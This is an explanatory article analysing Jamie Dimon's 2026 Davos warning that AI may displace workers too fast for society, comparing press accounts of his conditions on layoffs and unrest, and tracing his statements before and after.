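# Jamie Dimon's Davos 2026 warning that AI may move too fast for society

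## What Dimon said at Davos

Jamie Dimon is the chairman and chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States. On 21 January 2026, he discussed artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs in an interview at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. He said that his bank would use AI regardless of its effect on jobs, that the technology "may go too fast for society", and that civil unrest would follow if millions of people lost well-paid work all at once. He wanted governments and companies to plan for that, and said his bank would accept limits on mass layoffs if they were needed to save society.

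### The Forum, the bank and the week

The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit organisation in Geneva that brings business executives together with politicians, officials and academics. The Forum's *Our Mission* gives 1971 as its founding year. The Forum's main event is its meeting in the Alpine resort of Davos. The 2026 meeting ran from 19 to 23 January, according to the Forum's *How Davos dialogue delivers* (2026). Almost 3,000 people came. The Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) counts 64 heads of state and government and 830 chief executives among them.

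Dimon, then 69, had been chief executive of JPMorgan Chase since 1 January 2006 and became chairman a year after that, according to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Jamie Dimon*. The bank lends to consumers and companies, processes payments, manages assets and does investment banking. JPMorganChase (2026) reported assets of $4.4 trillion at the end of 2025, and JPMorganChase's *Financial highlights 2025* lists 318,512 employees at that date, about 1,300 more than a year earlier.

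Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed Dimon on stage for about half an hour. Most of Davos was focused that day on Greenland, which belongs to Denmark and which Donald Trump wanted to acquire. Trump had threatened a 10% tariff on eight European allies in the dispute. *Trump finds a ‘solution’ to Greenland crisis* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he withdrew a threat of force in his Davos speech that Wednesday and dropped the tariffs a few hours later, after meeting the head of NATO. Dimon had spoken earlier that day. He was also in a dispute with Trump, who had posted over the weekend that he would sue JPMorgan Chase, according to Yahoo Finance's *Jamie Dimon Declares Himself A 'Globalist' In Davos*. Dimon's interview covered both AI and foreign policy. AP's *Trump steals the show in Davos* (2026) quotes Jane Harman, a former Democratic congresswoman, who thought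 there had been "two Davoses", one where industrial leaders talked about AI and another, on foreign policy, that a single person dominated.

At the time, the leading AI systems had reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) could finish some programming work that takes a person several hours. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) lists both among the findings of that report, which more than 30 countries and international organisations backed. Agents could reliably complete only tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, according to a passage of the same report in *AI Safety* (2026), and the systems still failed at some simple things.

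The fullest record of the interview is a transcript from the World Economic Forum, but it contains errors. The phrase "runk trucks" appears in a sentence about what AI makes possible, and towards the end the interviewer's questions run into Dimon's answers. The trade publication Banking Dive and Computer Weekly's *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to ‘save society’* quote many of the same passages in slightly different words, and a few of the differences affect the meaning.

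### From the bank's AI to everyone's jobs

Minton Beddoes opened by asking Dimon about his success and his regrets. He said that he had sometimes waited too long, and she used the phrase to turn to AI. He said AI now had its own seat at the management table at JPMorgan Chase, and every business review included a list of questions about it. He mentioned about 500 uses and an in-house language model with 150,000 weekly users. *Jamie Dimon says government should have power to intervene* (Umoh, 2026) gives the number of users as 50,000. Dimon compared AI to the internet and electricity, but said, "It is not going to roll out over 20 years." He raised speed as a commercial matter, before the conversation turned to jobs.

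Asked whether AI would make the bank more efficient or reinvent it, Dimon said it could do both, and that agents were the step that could change the business. He recalled that two decades ago his competitors were banks such as Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Bank of America. He now added Stripe, PayPal, Chime, SoFi and Revolut, technology companies that sell payment or banking services. Some of them compete for a small part of the business and others for all of it. "If you put your head in the sand, you will lose," he said. Most of what he went on to say about jobs depends on this belief. If a bank that holds back on AI loses its customers to one that doesn't, it has little choice but to deploy AI, meaning to use it in actual work.

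Minton Beddoes then asked about the economy as a whole. She wanted to know whether Dimon agreed with those who expected half of all entry-level white-collar jobs to be gone in one to five years, and whether he foresaw a "cataclysmic" effect on the labour market. "Yeah, I don't know about that," he said. HR Grapevine's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon says governments should help manage AI's workforce impact* (2026) quotes the same words. He could have been politely disagreeing or admitting that he did not know. The rest of his answer leaves both readings open because he offered no forecast of his own.

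Asking and answering his own questions, Dimon said that AI would eliminate jobs, change jobs and "probably" add some. He gave no numbers, so the interview doesn't show whether he expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created overall, though his later guess about his own bank suggests he expected a net loss there. He also repeated the point about competition on a larger scale: "your competitors are gonna use it and countries are gonna use it."

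### "Too fast for society"

In the January 2026 interview, Dimon said of AI, "However, I do think it may go too fast for society," the sentence the interview became known for. He was describing a possibility, and did not say that AI was already moving too fast or was bound to. He added that if AI did go too fast, government and business would have to step in.

Published versions of that remark differ in strength. In the Forum's transcript, the two "must step in together". Banking Dive quotes him as saying they "in a collaborative way should step in together", and Computer Weekly's scrambled version also includes the words "in a collaborative". The Forum seems to have tidied the sentence, and "must" is probably stronger than what Dimon said.

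Dimon said the purpose of stepping in was to find a way to retrain people "or move it over time". Judging by what he said a minute later, the second phrase seems to mean spreading the job losses from a new technology over years instead of letting them come at once. His model for helping workers was Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. When a town loses a factory, he said, you have income assistance, relocation, early retirement and retraining. "We may have to do that," he added. He thought "we" were already doing it, apparently meaning JPMorgan Chase and its own staff.

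Minton Beddoes pointed out that TAA had not been a great success. The Forum's transcript attributes to Dimon the reply that it was "incredibly poorly done" in the United States, but Computer Weekly attributes those words to Minton Beddoes and reports that Dimon agreed. Computer Weekly may well be right, since the transcript merges the two speakers elsewhere. In both versions, Dimon accepts that the programme failed and says that "something that works this time" has to be ready. He did not say what would make the next attempt work.

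### The truck drivers

Minton Beddoes asked what the US government and others needed to be doing right now, given the speed of the technology. According to the transcript, Dimon answered, "Have plan to retrain people, relocate people, income assist people." The business magazine Fortune (2026) quotes the opening words as "I have a plan" and presents the plan as his own for protecting the bank's employees. The transcript's wording, which makes the answer advice to governments, fits better because the question was about governments.

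He then set out what he called a "thought exercise". The United States has 2 million commercial trucks. AI might eventually let someone run them at the push of a button, which would save lives, move goods faster and cut carbon dioxide emissions. "It obviously makes sense," he said. He then asked whether you should do it all at once if 2 million people would go from earning $150,000 a year driving to a next job that might pay $25,000. "No," he said. "You'll have civil unrest. So therefore, phase it in."

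Dimon gave no source for his figures. In his example, he assumes that driverless trucks work and are worth having, so he objects only to the timing. He predicted unrest for a case in which a very large number of people lose their jobs at once and fall from good pay to poor pay. He made no claim about the same losses spread over ten years, or about workers whose next job paid nearly as much. He also did not describe the unrest. The term usually means riots, sabotage and disorderly mass protest, as opposed to discontent expressed through votes, strikes or lawful campaigns.

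Minton Beddoes had started the discussion by asking about young office workers, the kind of people a bank hires, but Dimon's example was about drivers, few of whom work for banks. He never said whether he thought office workers who lost their jobs would react the same way.

### The exchange about layoffs

Minton Beddoes asked how anyone could phase in AI. "Just tell them you can't layoff 2 million truckers tomorrow," Dimon replied, according to the Forum's transcript. He did not say who would tell them, so she asked whether he wanted the government to tell him that he could not lay off "a whole bunch of people" at JPMorgan.

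"We would agree," he said, and then "If we have to do that to save society". The transcript puts a full stop between the two, so that he agrees unconditionally and the "if" begins a new remark about productivity. Banking Dive and Umoh join them, so that the bank would agree *if* this were necessary to save society. That makes better sense, since a chief executive has little reason to give the state a general veto over his staffing. The condition is also demanding, because Dimon was talking about an emergency, not ordinary restructuring.

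Dimon went straight on to the benefits, saying that society would produce more and "we're gonna cure a lot of cancers." He said "you're not gonna slow it down," but that people could have plans in place in case the technology "does something terrible".

Minton Beddoes pressed him again, asking whether the government should tell companies that they could not lay people off. "No, I think it should be done at more of a local level," Dimon said. The rest of his sentence is hard to follow in the transcript, but in it someone tells "a JP Morgan" that it should "put your incentives to put in place" to retrain people. Banking Dive takes him to mean that local governments would offer companies incentives to retrain workers and slow the pace of change. Umoh describes negotiations between governments and employers rather than sweeping federal mandates. In both accounts, he preferred incentives or negotiation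 to a ban on layoffs. He then asked himself whether you could slow this down and give people income assistance, and answered, "Yeah, we could do stuff like that." He added that the bank was not going to get rid of all its employees tomorrow because of AI.

Within about a minute, Dimon had said both "We would agree" and "No". The answers are compatible because they addressed different questions. Minton Beddoes first asked about his own bank, and he told her what it would accept in an extreme case. She then asked who should be doing this in general, and he told her which policy he would choose. He did not propose a ban on layoffs. The "No" is the less surprising answer, given his other comments in the interview. He thought it wrong for government to involve itself extensively in pricing, and he said he knew nobody, Democrat or Republican, who believed that sending another trillion dollars to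 Washington would improve anything.

A second apparent contradiction is harder to clear up. Dimon said that "you're not gonna slow it down" and, moments later, that one could "slow this down". "It" probably referred to the technology, with its cures and extra production, and "this" to job cuts by a particular employer. A bank can separate the two for a while by installing the software and letting the people whose work it does move to other posts or leave in their own time. That is much harder for a haulage company, a difficulty Dimon did not discuss. Once the company has switched to driverless trucks, its drivers have no driving left to do, so spreading out the job losses means spreading out the deployment as well.

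### Fewer staff in five years, and the rest of the interview

Minton Beddoes asked whether, without any such intervention, JPMorgan would have fewer employees in five years. Dimon said the bank was still growing around the world, "but my guess is there'll be fewer employees, yeah." He did not say how many fewer. Banking Dive reports the decline as an expected result of AI, and the context supports that, although Dimon did not name the cause. His guess is consistent with his assurance that the bank would not dismiss everyone tomorrow, because a firm of 318,512 people can shrink a good deal in five years just by not replacing those who retire or quit.

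The discussion of AI ended there, and Minton Beddoes turned to geopolitics. She mentioned Greenland but first asked how dangerous the moment was in general, and the transcript has no later question about the island. They then discussed NATO, tariffs, immigration and the independence of the US central bank. Dimon complained several times that journalists wanted "binary" answers, a complaint that is the theme of Pringle's (2026) article *Jamie Dimon is done being ‘binary’*. When Minton Beddoes asked about a "climate of fear" among American chief executives, the audience applauded, as Pringle (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon tells Davos*, and Dimon told the Davos elite that they had not done a particularly good job of making the world better.

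Dimon dropped his caution on credit-card interest rates, which Trump wanted to cap at 10%. He said the cap "would be an economic disaster". When Minton Beddoes remarked on the contrast with his reluctance to criticise the president's foreign policy, Dimon explained that he knew exactly what effect the cap would have, whereas geopolitics was "more qualitative". He mostly spoke about AI and jobs as he did about geopolitics, with "may", "probably" and "my guess", and it is reasonable to take those words at face value. But he said "you'll have" when he predicted unrest, although he had no more of a calculation for that than for his other predictions about AI and jobs.

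Near the end of the interview, Dimon returned to workers' incomes without mentioning AI. He said jobs were getting a little harder to find and poorer households had too little saved for emergencies. He would double the earned income tax credit, a payment through the US tax system to people in low-paid work, and drop the requirement to have children. Someone earning $14,000 would get a cheque for $12,000. He put the cost at about $60 billion and thought growth would probably cover it. He gave no cost for any other form of income support in the interview. Because the credit tops up wages, the truck driver in his example would receive it only after finding the $25,000 job.

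### The argument, premise by premise

Dimon was answering questions on a stage and did not lay out a proof. Put in order, though, his remarks on AI and jobs make a fairly tight argument:

1. Companies and countries will deploy AI, because their rivals will. Dimon asserted this flatly.
2. AI will eliminate jobs, while changing others and probably adding some. The elimination is again a flat assertion, with no figure attached.
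3. The losses may come faster than workers and institutions can adjust. This is a possibility only, and Dimon gave it no probability and no date.
4. If very many people lose good jobs at once and can find only much worse ones, there will be civil unrest. The claim is conditional. Dimon was sure of the consequence and did not say that the condition would be met.
5. Past help for displaced workers in the United States failed, but a better programme is possible. He conceded the failure outright. The possibility of doing better he assumed.
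6. Government and business should therefore prepare now, with plans for retraining, relocation and income support, and for a phase-in if it comes to that. The advice to prepare is unconditional. Carrying out the plans depends on whether AI does go too fast.

Dimon's argument does not depend on the forecast Minton Beddoes put to him, that half of entry-level office jobs could vanish in five years. Someone who finds that forecast absurd can still accept the argument if they think a sudden wave of job losses is possible, would do great damage, and would cost little to prepare for by comparison. A good month of employment figures is therefore unlikely to refute it. The argument is also hard to confirm, because Dimon did not say what speed would be too fast.

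Dimon's least supported claim is that assistance can work next time. He offered nothing for it beyond the need, and if it is false, most of what he wanted governments to prepare would not help. They would then have to rely mainly on the phase-in, which has its own problem. If firms must adopt AI because their competitors do, which was his first premise, then a firm that keeps people it no longer needs bears a cost that its competitors do not. A rule that bound every bank would remove this disadvantage, which may be part of why Dimon could say that JPMorgan Chase would agree to one. But he said he preferred a local arrangement, and one between a single employer and a city would leave the disadvantage in place unless the city paid for it.

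## How the press reported the warning

Much of the first coverage of Dimon's interview was not about AI. CNN's *Jamie Dimon hesitates to criticize Trump*, by Isidore and Egan, led with the credit-card cap and came to AI at the end. By mid-morning in New York, Fortune had published Pringle's story about Dimon's rebuke to the Davos elite. Dimon had expected this kind of coverage. When Minton Beddoes pressed him about fear among chief executives, he said she might want the one line "that gets a hook", and then said, "Here's your headline. I'm a globalist", a line that Yahoo Finance used.

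The articles that led with AI reported three different claims, each with some support in the same few minutes of Dimon's remarks. Some reported that AI must slow down, some that the government should stop companies from laying people off, and some that the disruption may happen faster than people can adapt.

### "AI must slow down"

The Guardian ran a headline about slowing the roll-out of AI, and Computer Weekly reported that Dimon urged a slowdown "to 'save society'". Eastern Eye's second-hand account, *AI may outpace society without safeguards, JP Morgan boss cautions*, was more tentative, reporting that governments and companies "may need to" slow deployment.

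Computer Weekly's headline has a basis, since Dimon wanted driverless trucks phased in, but the word "urges" presents a contingency plan as a demand. The headline also applies "save society" to the roll-out of AI in general, whereas Dimon used the phrase in answer to a question about layoffs at JPMorgan.

The most serious omission is in Computer Weekly, which quotes Dimon's remark that AI could "cure a lot of cancers" but leaves out a clause that follows in the same sentence of the World Economic Forum's transcript, "you're not gonna slow it down". Anyone reading an article about Dimon urging a slowdown needed to see that clause. Both Umoh and Fore (2026), in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*, printed it.

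In the Forum's transcript, Dimon's "Can you slow this down" looks like a question he puts to himself. CNN's Isidore and Egan punctuate it as part of a request that someone local makes to the bank: "Can we give you incentives to put in place to retrain these people", and can you slow this down? Dimon replies that the bank could do "stuff like that". CNN's reading makes better sense of the passage. Under it, a local authority would pay to slow job cuts, which is a much smaller proposal than slowing AI.

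### "The government should ban AI layoffs"

On the evening of the interview, Fortune published Umoh's article under a headline saying that government should have the power to intervene in mass layoffs caused by AI. By the next morning, Fore's headline said that Dimon "welcomes" a government ban.

The best evidence for this framing is Dimon's answer about how to phase AI in: "Just tell them you can't layoff 2 million truckers tomorrow." Fore and Banking Dive both dropped the first three words, leaving "You can't lay off 2 million truckers tomorrow," which could be ordinary management advice. The Forum's longer version is probably right, because Minton Beddoes immediately asked whether Dimon wanted the government to "tell" him the same thing about his bank.

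But Dimon answered "No" when she asked whether government should tell companies they cannot lay people off. Neither Fortune article quotes that "No", nor do CNN, Banking Dive, Computer Weekly or the American news site Observer, so the Forum's transcript is the only source for it. Umoh still conveyed the substance by reporting Dimon's preference for local negotiation. Fore wrote that Dimon would support intervention "especially if it comes from local incentives", which fits poorly with a headline about a ban, since an employer can refuse an incentive.

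"Welcomes" is also wrong because Dimon said his bank would agree to limits if society depended on it, not that it wanted them.

Fore's Fortune article also presented Dimon's advice to governments as a plan for his own staff. In the Observer, Tremayne-Pengelly's *Jamie Dimon Warns A.I. May Disrupt Workers Faster Than Society Can Adapt* (2026) correctly lists retraining, relocation and income assistance as programmes for governments to roll out. According to JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), the transcript of a session with investors on 23 February, Dimon explained that his Davos answer had concerned public policy and added, "This is not JPMorgan I'm talking about".

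The question Dimon was answering matters more than whether he said "I have a plan" or "have a plan", which is hard to tell from print. In Fore's version, the remark is an employer's reassurance to its staff, and it supports Fore's suggestion that workers may find "unlikely allies" in billionaires such as Dimon.

### "Disruption may outpace adaptation"

Tremayne-Pengelly's headline is close to a paraphrase of Dimon's remark that "it may go too fast for society", and it keeps the "may". Banking Dive opened with the same remark and described collaboration between government and business as "potentially" necessary. This framing is the most accurate of the three as a summary of what Dimon believed. It is also the least informative, because a reader who saw only the headline would learn that he was worried but not what he wanted anyone to do.

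The body of the Observer article is less careful. Tremayne-Pengelly wrote that JPMorgan would accept a slower roll-out of AI if necessary, and quoted Dimon's "We would agree" as evidence. But Dimon had agreed to limit layoffs, which a bank can do without slowing its roll-out of AI.

Most of the coverage left out another of Dimon's hedges. When asked about the forecast for entry-level office jobs, he replied, "I don't know about that." HR Grapevine included both the question and the reply, but CNN and Computer Weekly started their quotations just after those words, with his advice about not putting your head in the sand.

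### What happened to the conditions

Dimon attached conditions to both his prediction of unrest and his agreement about layoffs. Six articles reproduce enough of the interview to show how the press reported those conditions.

| Article | What brings unrest | What Dimon would agree to | Local arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umoh | Sudden, concentrated job losses | Limits on layoffs, to avoid social breakdown | Yes |
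| Isidore and Egan | "Massive job cuts" | Limits on layoffs, to save society | Yes, quoted at length |
| Tremayne-Pengelly | Drivers losing jobs and most of their pay | A slower roll-out of AI, to save society | No |
| Banking Dive | Drivers losing jobs; no mention of pay | Limits on layoffs, to save society | Yes |
| Fore | Rushed AI layoffs "without safeguards" | Limits on layoffs, to save society | In passing |
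| Computer Weekly | Rapid roll-out; also drivers losing jobs and pay | No mention of the agreement | No |

Umoh and CNN left out the truck drivers, which seems fair. Dimon called them a thought exercise, so he evidently had a more general point in mind, and both articles kept the idea of large and sudden job losses. Leaving out the fall in pay matters more, because without it his prediction covers any mass layoff, including one after which most people soon find similar work.

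Computer Weekly overstated the warning most. It opened by reporting that the rapid roll-out of AI "will cause" unrest unless governments and companies act together, which makes unrest the expected result of the technology rather than of one extreme case. Banking Dive slightly understated the warning, writing that such a layoff "could" spark unrest when Dimon had said "You'll have" it.

### Misquotations

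Some differences between the published quotations come from tidying up Dimon's ungrammatical speech. The Forum quoted him as saying that government and business "must" step in, while Banking Dive used "should". In the Observer they "need collaborative ways" to do so, and in CNN's version they merely "can collaborate together". The quotations are therefore unreliable evidence of how forcefully he called for intervention.

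CNN also printed "We'll add some jobs probably" where the transcript has "Will it add some jobs? Probably." The two sound almost the same aloud, but CNN's version could be read as a promise of hiring at JPMorgan, and Dimon guessed a few minutes later that the bank would shrink. CNN made a smaller slip in quoting him as saying "social unrest", where the transcript and the other outlets have "civil unrest".

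Computer Weekly joined two of Dimon's answers into one quotation, which is harder to excuse. It quotes him listing income assistance, relocation, early retirement and retraining, then saying, "We may have to do that…to save society." He said the words before the ellipsis about help for workers and the words after it in a reply about layoffs, after Minton Beddoes had spoken four more times. An ellipsis normally marks a cut within one statement, but this one changes what "that" refers to and turns Dimon's condition for accepting limits on layoffs into a reason for retraining people.

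Accounts differ on whether Dimon or Minton Beddoes called Trade Adjustment Assistance "incredibly poorly done". Fore and the Forum's transcript attribute the remark to the same speaker, while Computer Weekly attributes it to the other. The difference matters little, because Dimon himself told investors in February that the programme "didn't work".

The least reliable quotations appear in secondhand reports. *'Civil unrest': JPMorgan’s CEO warns of risks with rapid AI rollout*, from the human-resources trade publication HRD, credits the Guardian but quotes a phrase about the "huge benefits" of AI as Dimon's, when the Guardian's reporters wrote it. TokenRing's *The ‘Save Society’ Ultimatum* (2026), a syndicated article, quotes Dimon as calling AI's benefits "extraordinary and unavoidable". That phrase is not in the transcript, where he uses "extraordinary" for the brain power and money going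 into AI. The word "ultimatum" in the title is also inaccurate, because Dimon made no demand or threat.

### How the story travelled

The claim about a ban is the easiest to trace between publications. Fore published it on 22 January. Four days later, Estrada (2026) wrote about Dimon in Fortune's newsletter for finance executives, and the news aggregator Briefly picked up the piece. Briefly's extract, *How leaders like Jamie Dimon and Microsoft president Brad Smith are trying*, repeats that Dimon would "even welcome government bans" and cites Fortune, so this is Fortune citing itself rather than a separate report. Another Briefly item, *Jamie Dimon wants government to restrict AI layoffs*, has a similar headline but includes the question, the reply and the condition.

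*Technology & innovation*, a briefing from the staffing company Kelly Services, reported the interview better than several newsrooms did. It reduced the interview to a few points but kept most of the conditions: *if* AI upends the labour market dramatically, business and government *could* collaborate on retraining.

Oregon's state legislature has on file a copy of Tremayne-Pengelly's article that someone saved on 9 February. The copy gives neither the filer's name nor a bill number, and it is unclear whether any legislator relied on it. The article described the country's largest bank as willing to accept a slower roll-out of AI.

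At the investor session on 23 February, Ebrahim Poonawala, an analyst at Bank of America, recalled that Dimon had talked at Davos about policymakers perhaps "banning layoffs due to AI". Dimon replied, "I wasn't talking about banning layoffs." He was right that he had not proposed a ban, but the press had not invented the subject. He had said that somebody should tell employers they could not dismiss 2 million drivers "tomorrow", which is a temporary prohibition.

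Investor's Business Daily's *U.S. Needs To Plan For AI Jobs Wipeout* (2026) reported the correction the next day. It described his Davos position as a willingness "to defer layoffs at the government's behest" if society needed saving. "Defer" is more accurate than "ban", because Dimon was concerned throughout with timing. A day later, Fortune's *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covered the same investor session but left out the denial and repeated the claim that Dimon would welcome a government ban on mass AI layoffs. This was no longer just a matter of shortening his Davos remarks, because Dimon had publicly rejected that description at the session.

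### Opponents, allies and critics

Some coverage presented Dimon as the opposite of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told Davos that AI was creating jobs. Eastern Eye contrasted him with people who expect AI to create more jobs than it removes. These contrasts are exaggerated, because Dimon was worried about speed. A boom in work for electricians would not resolve that worry if truck drivers lost their jobs faster than they could retrain.

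A Reuters round-up of the week left Dimon out, at least in the version that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published as *‘Jobs, jobs, jobs’ the AI mantra in Davos* (2026). In it, top executives agree that new jobs will replace old ones, and the doubts about what AI means for workers come mainly from union leaders. Including Dimon, an executive who also voiced concern, would have made that division less clear.

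The coverage was mostly sympathetic to Dimon. Fore thought his remarks would reassure workers because they showed a business leader taking the social harm of layoffs seriously. Of the six articles, only Fore's gave readers a sense of scale, citing the recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted about 55,000 job cuts tied to AI in 2025. None of the six articles questioned whether 2 million drivers could lose their jobs at once.

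A month later, Investor's Business Daily called Dimon's trucking scenario unlikely because manufacturers can build only so many large trucks, especially autonomous ones. It also suspected that he chose drivers because a government solution seems more clearly necessary for them than for office workers. The manufacturing limit weakens the thought experiment as a guide to policy, though it doesn't refute it. If factories can produce driverless trucks only gradually, much of the phase-in will happen without anyone requiring it. Software that does office work has no such production limit.

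## What Dimon said about AI and jobs before and after Davos

Dimon had made most of his Davos argument in an interview three months earlier. He repeated parts of it through 2026, and by July he was telling people to calm down about AI and jobs.

### From "may" to "will", 2023–2025

Every April, Dimon writes a long letter to JPMorgan Chase's shareholders about the previous year. In April 2023, he called AI "extraordinary and groundbreaking", according to Khairi's *On all things Jamie Dimon*. AI was a side subject that year. *6 takeaways from JPMorgan Chase CEO Jamie Dimon's annual letter to shareholders* (Prakash, 2023) mentioned his "few choice words" about it after covering interest rates, the job market and the banking crisis.

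In his next letter, which JPMorganChase published in April 2024, Dimon put AI first among the issues facing the company. He thought its consequences might match those of the printing press, the steam engine or electricity. He wrote that AI could "augment virtually every job" and "may reduce certain job categories or roles, but it may create others as well." He promised to "aggressively retrain and redeploy" any staff it affected. These comments on jobs concerned the bank's own employees. His only comment about society at large was that the bank did not know the full effect of AI or how fast it would come.

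Two remarks in the letter that JPMorganChase published in April 2025, which has no heading on AI, bear on what Dimon said at Davos. He wrote that the damage trade had done to some Americans, in lost jobs and lower wages, "was never rectified", the same lesson he later drew from Trade Adjustment Assistance. But in a list of the country's faults, he also cited "unions fighting new technologies" as an example of selfishness, alongside businesses getting tax breaks. Nine months later he recommended phasing in driverless trucks to protect drivers, which a drivers' union might well ask for. He could hold both views, since a phase-in delays a technology without rejecting it, but he had become noticeably more sympathetic to workers whose jobs new technology threatens.

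In these sources, Dimon first put the whole argument together in October 2025. *Jamie Dimon's worldview* (2025) is the transcript of his interview with Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, at the magazine's Most Powerful Women Summit in Washington. He said AI "will eliminate jobs", as tractors and cars had, and that people should stop "sticking their heads in the sand". If it happened too fast, he said, government and business should work out how to "save jobs, save people" through retraining, income assistance and early retirement. He warned that if people making $150,000 were thrown onto the street and their next job paid $30,000, "You'll have a revolution." In the meantime, he advised companies to get good at using AI and deploy it, "and we'll figure it out."

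At Davos, Dimon added the trucks, the phase-in and the failure of past assistance, and lowered the next job's pay in his example to $25,000. He had not specified the workers' occupation in the October version, so the $150,000 was probably a round number for a good salary rather than an estimate of what truck drivers earn.

Dimon also told Shontell that in routine tasks such as reconciliations, where staff check that two sets of records agree, "all of a sudden your headcount's down 40%" and a 12-day job takes 12 hours or 12 minutes. But he added that sometimes the gain came from improving the procedure and was "not even really AI", which suggests it can be hard to tell which job losses AI caused.

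### Preparing for a problem he did not predict

At the investor session in February 2026 where he denied having proposed a ban on layoffs, Dimon said he was "not predicting" a problem, only saying that "now's the time to start thinking" about what to do if one came, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. He also repeated his example of truck drivers suddenly losing their jobs. In January he had predicted that this would lead to civil unrest. Now he called it "kind of really bad, kind of civilly", asked whether society should agree to it, and answered, "I don't think so." That is closer to a moral judgement than a forecast, although his wording is unclear and he may still have had unrest in mind.

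Six weeks later, he published the most careful version of his view in his *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders* (2026), dated 6 April. His remarks on AI came under a heading about implementing it "properly and fast". As at Davos, he expected AI to spread quickly and to cure some cancers. He also wrote that it would "eventually reduce the workweek in the developed world", but gave no date or number of hours. He counted the shorter week as a benefit without saying whether people would earn less, though it would be a benefit only if their pay held up.

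Dimon wrote that AI "will definitely eliminate some jobs, while it enhances others". He said it would also create many jobs, some in cybersecurity and AI itself and some that nobody can foresee, and noted that employers were already short of workers for many well-paid jobs. But he warned of "a possibility that AI deployment will move faster than workforce adaptation". In earlier transformations, he wrote, labour had time to adjust and retrain. He proposed the same remedies he had listed at Davos, with business and government providing the incentives.

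This is more precise than anything he said on stage. The danger he described is a period when the old jobs are gone and the people who held them cannot yet do the new ones. When he discusses AI in the letter, he does not mention unrest, the phase-in or any limit on layoffs. Shareholder letters are more guarded than live interviews, so the omission may not mean much.

Coverage of the letter conflicted. Yahoo Finance's *Jamie Dimon Highlights Iran War, Private Credit, And AI-Driven Job Losses* put job losses among the major risks to the United States. The aggregator QOSHE's *Shorter workweeks and cancer cures* (2026) carried the view that Dimon had given AI disruption "an optimistic spin". The second account is more accurate. Dimon listed eight large unresolved risks in the letter, from geopolitics to cyberattacks, but did not include job losses from AI. He mentioned AI in that list only because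 it would make cyberattacks worse.

Dimon made no claim about AI and jobs in his 29 May interview at the Reagan National Economic Forum. Morgan Brennan of the business channel CNBC interviewed him for the Reagan Foundation's *Conversation with Jamie Dimon* (2026). The transcript, *JPMorgan Chase CEO Jamie Dimon speaks at Reagan National Economic Forum* (2026), mentions AI as spending that adds to short-run inflation and as one source of excitement in the stock market. When Brennan asked which risk got too little attention, Dimon named geopolitics.

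He attributed popular anger to stagnant incomes rather than AI. The poorest 30% of Americans still had jobs, he said, but their incomes had not risen for 25 years. He again proposed a larger earned income tax credit for them, estimating its cost at about $50 billion, compared with the $60 billion he had given in Davos. He expected it to pay for itself by drawing people into work. He also repeated that training in work skills had to be local.

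### "Breathless"

In mid-July, Dimon told people to stop being "breathless" about losing jobs to AI. His reason was that technology has historically created new jobs, according to Revell (2026) in *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs*. Dimon also cited his own bank as an example of an employer that retrains and moves people instead of cutting headcount.

In April, Dimon was worried about timing. He wrote that workers in earlier transformations had time that workers might not have now. His July argument from history was about the number of jobs, so if he was right in April, that history is less comforting than he made it sound.

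The same month, he told investors not to expect AI to raise profit margins much because other companies were adopting it too, according to *JPMorgan Chase a révélé que l'IA avait permis à la banque*, on the French technology site Developpez. This applies his Davos premise about competition to profits. If competition passes most of the savings on to customers, employers will not have higher profits with which to support the people they displace, which complicates his hopes for retraining.

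A much larger number appeared on 1 December in the headline *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* (2026). The warning came from the bank, not from Dimon, who had declined to endorse a forecast of that kind at Davos. Jobs that "face disruption" may change without disappearing, so the figure is better read as an estimate of how many jobs involve work AI could do or alter than as a count of coming layoffs.

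### The pace of AI, and cyberattacks

At Davos and in the April letter, Dimon was concerned with deployment. In a video clip apparently from October 2026, he seems to have been talking about how quickly AI itself was improving. The clip comes with a short Chinese summary from 华尔街见闻, *摩根大通CEO：AI进化太快，五周前不敢想的事，现在已经实现* (roughly, "JPMorgan CEO: AI is evolving too fast, and things unthinkable five weeks ago are already here"). According to the summary, Dimon compared AI to a tsunami and said its impact was equal to or greater than that of the industrial revolution. He said that regulators could not stop it, because open and closed models were everywhere and China and other countries were pushing ahead, and that people could only do their best to manage it.

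The summary does not give his English words, so the website may have added some of the drama. Most of the content was familiar. He had compared AI to the steam engine in 2024 and had said at Davos that "you're not gonna slow it down". The remark about the five weeks was new, but it was about what AI can do. Employers may take years to use a new ability, so the remark does not show that he thought job losses were speeding up.

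Dimon has been more definite about cyberattacks than about jobs. In 2024 he told shareholders that criminals were already using AI to try to break into companies' systems. In an April 2026 letter, he wrote that AI would "almost surely" make cyber risk worse, while he called it "a possibility" that jobs would disappear faster than workers could adapt.

Dimon became blunter after the AI company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that Anthropic at first restricted it to selected organisations. He called the risks a "real issue" and said "you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos", according to a profile published with a second forum transcript, *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon Delivers Remarks At Reagan National Economic Forum* (2026). The profile draws on several of his appearances, and neither phrase is in the full transcript, so he probably said them elsewhere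 that spring.

*Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) reports that in early August Dimon was trying to unite American companies around a common approach to AI risk, according to two people familiar with the matter. The discussions were about shared safeguards, which suggests that the risks concerned security and control of the systems, not layoffs. In November he compared using the most advanced AI for cyber defence to buying fire extinguishers from arsonists, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs*. His complaint seems to be that the companies selling the protection also make the models that expose the weaknesses.

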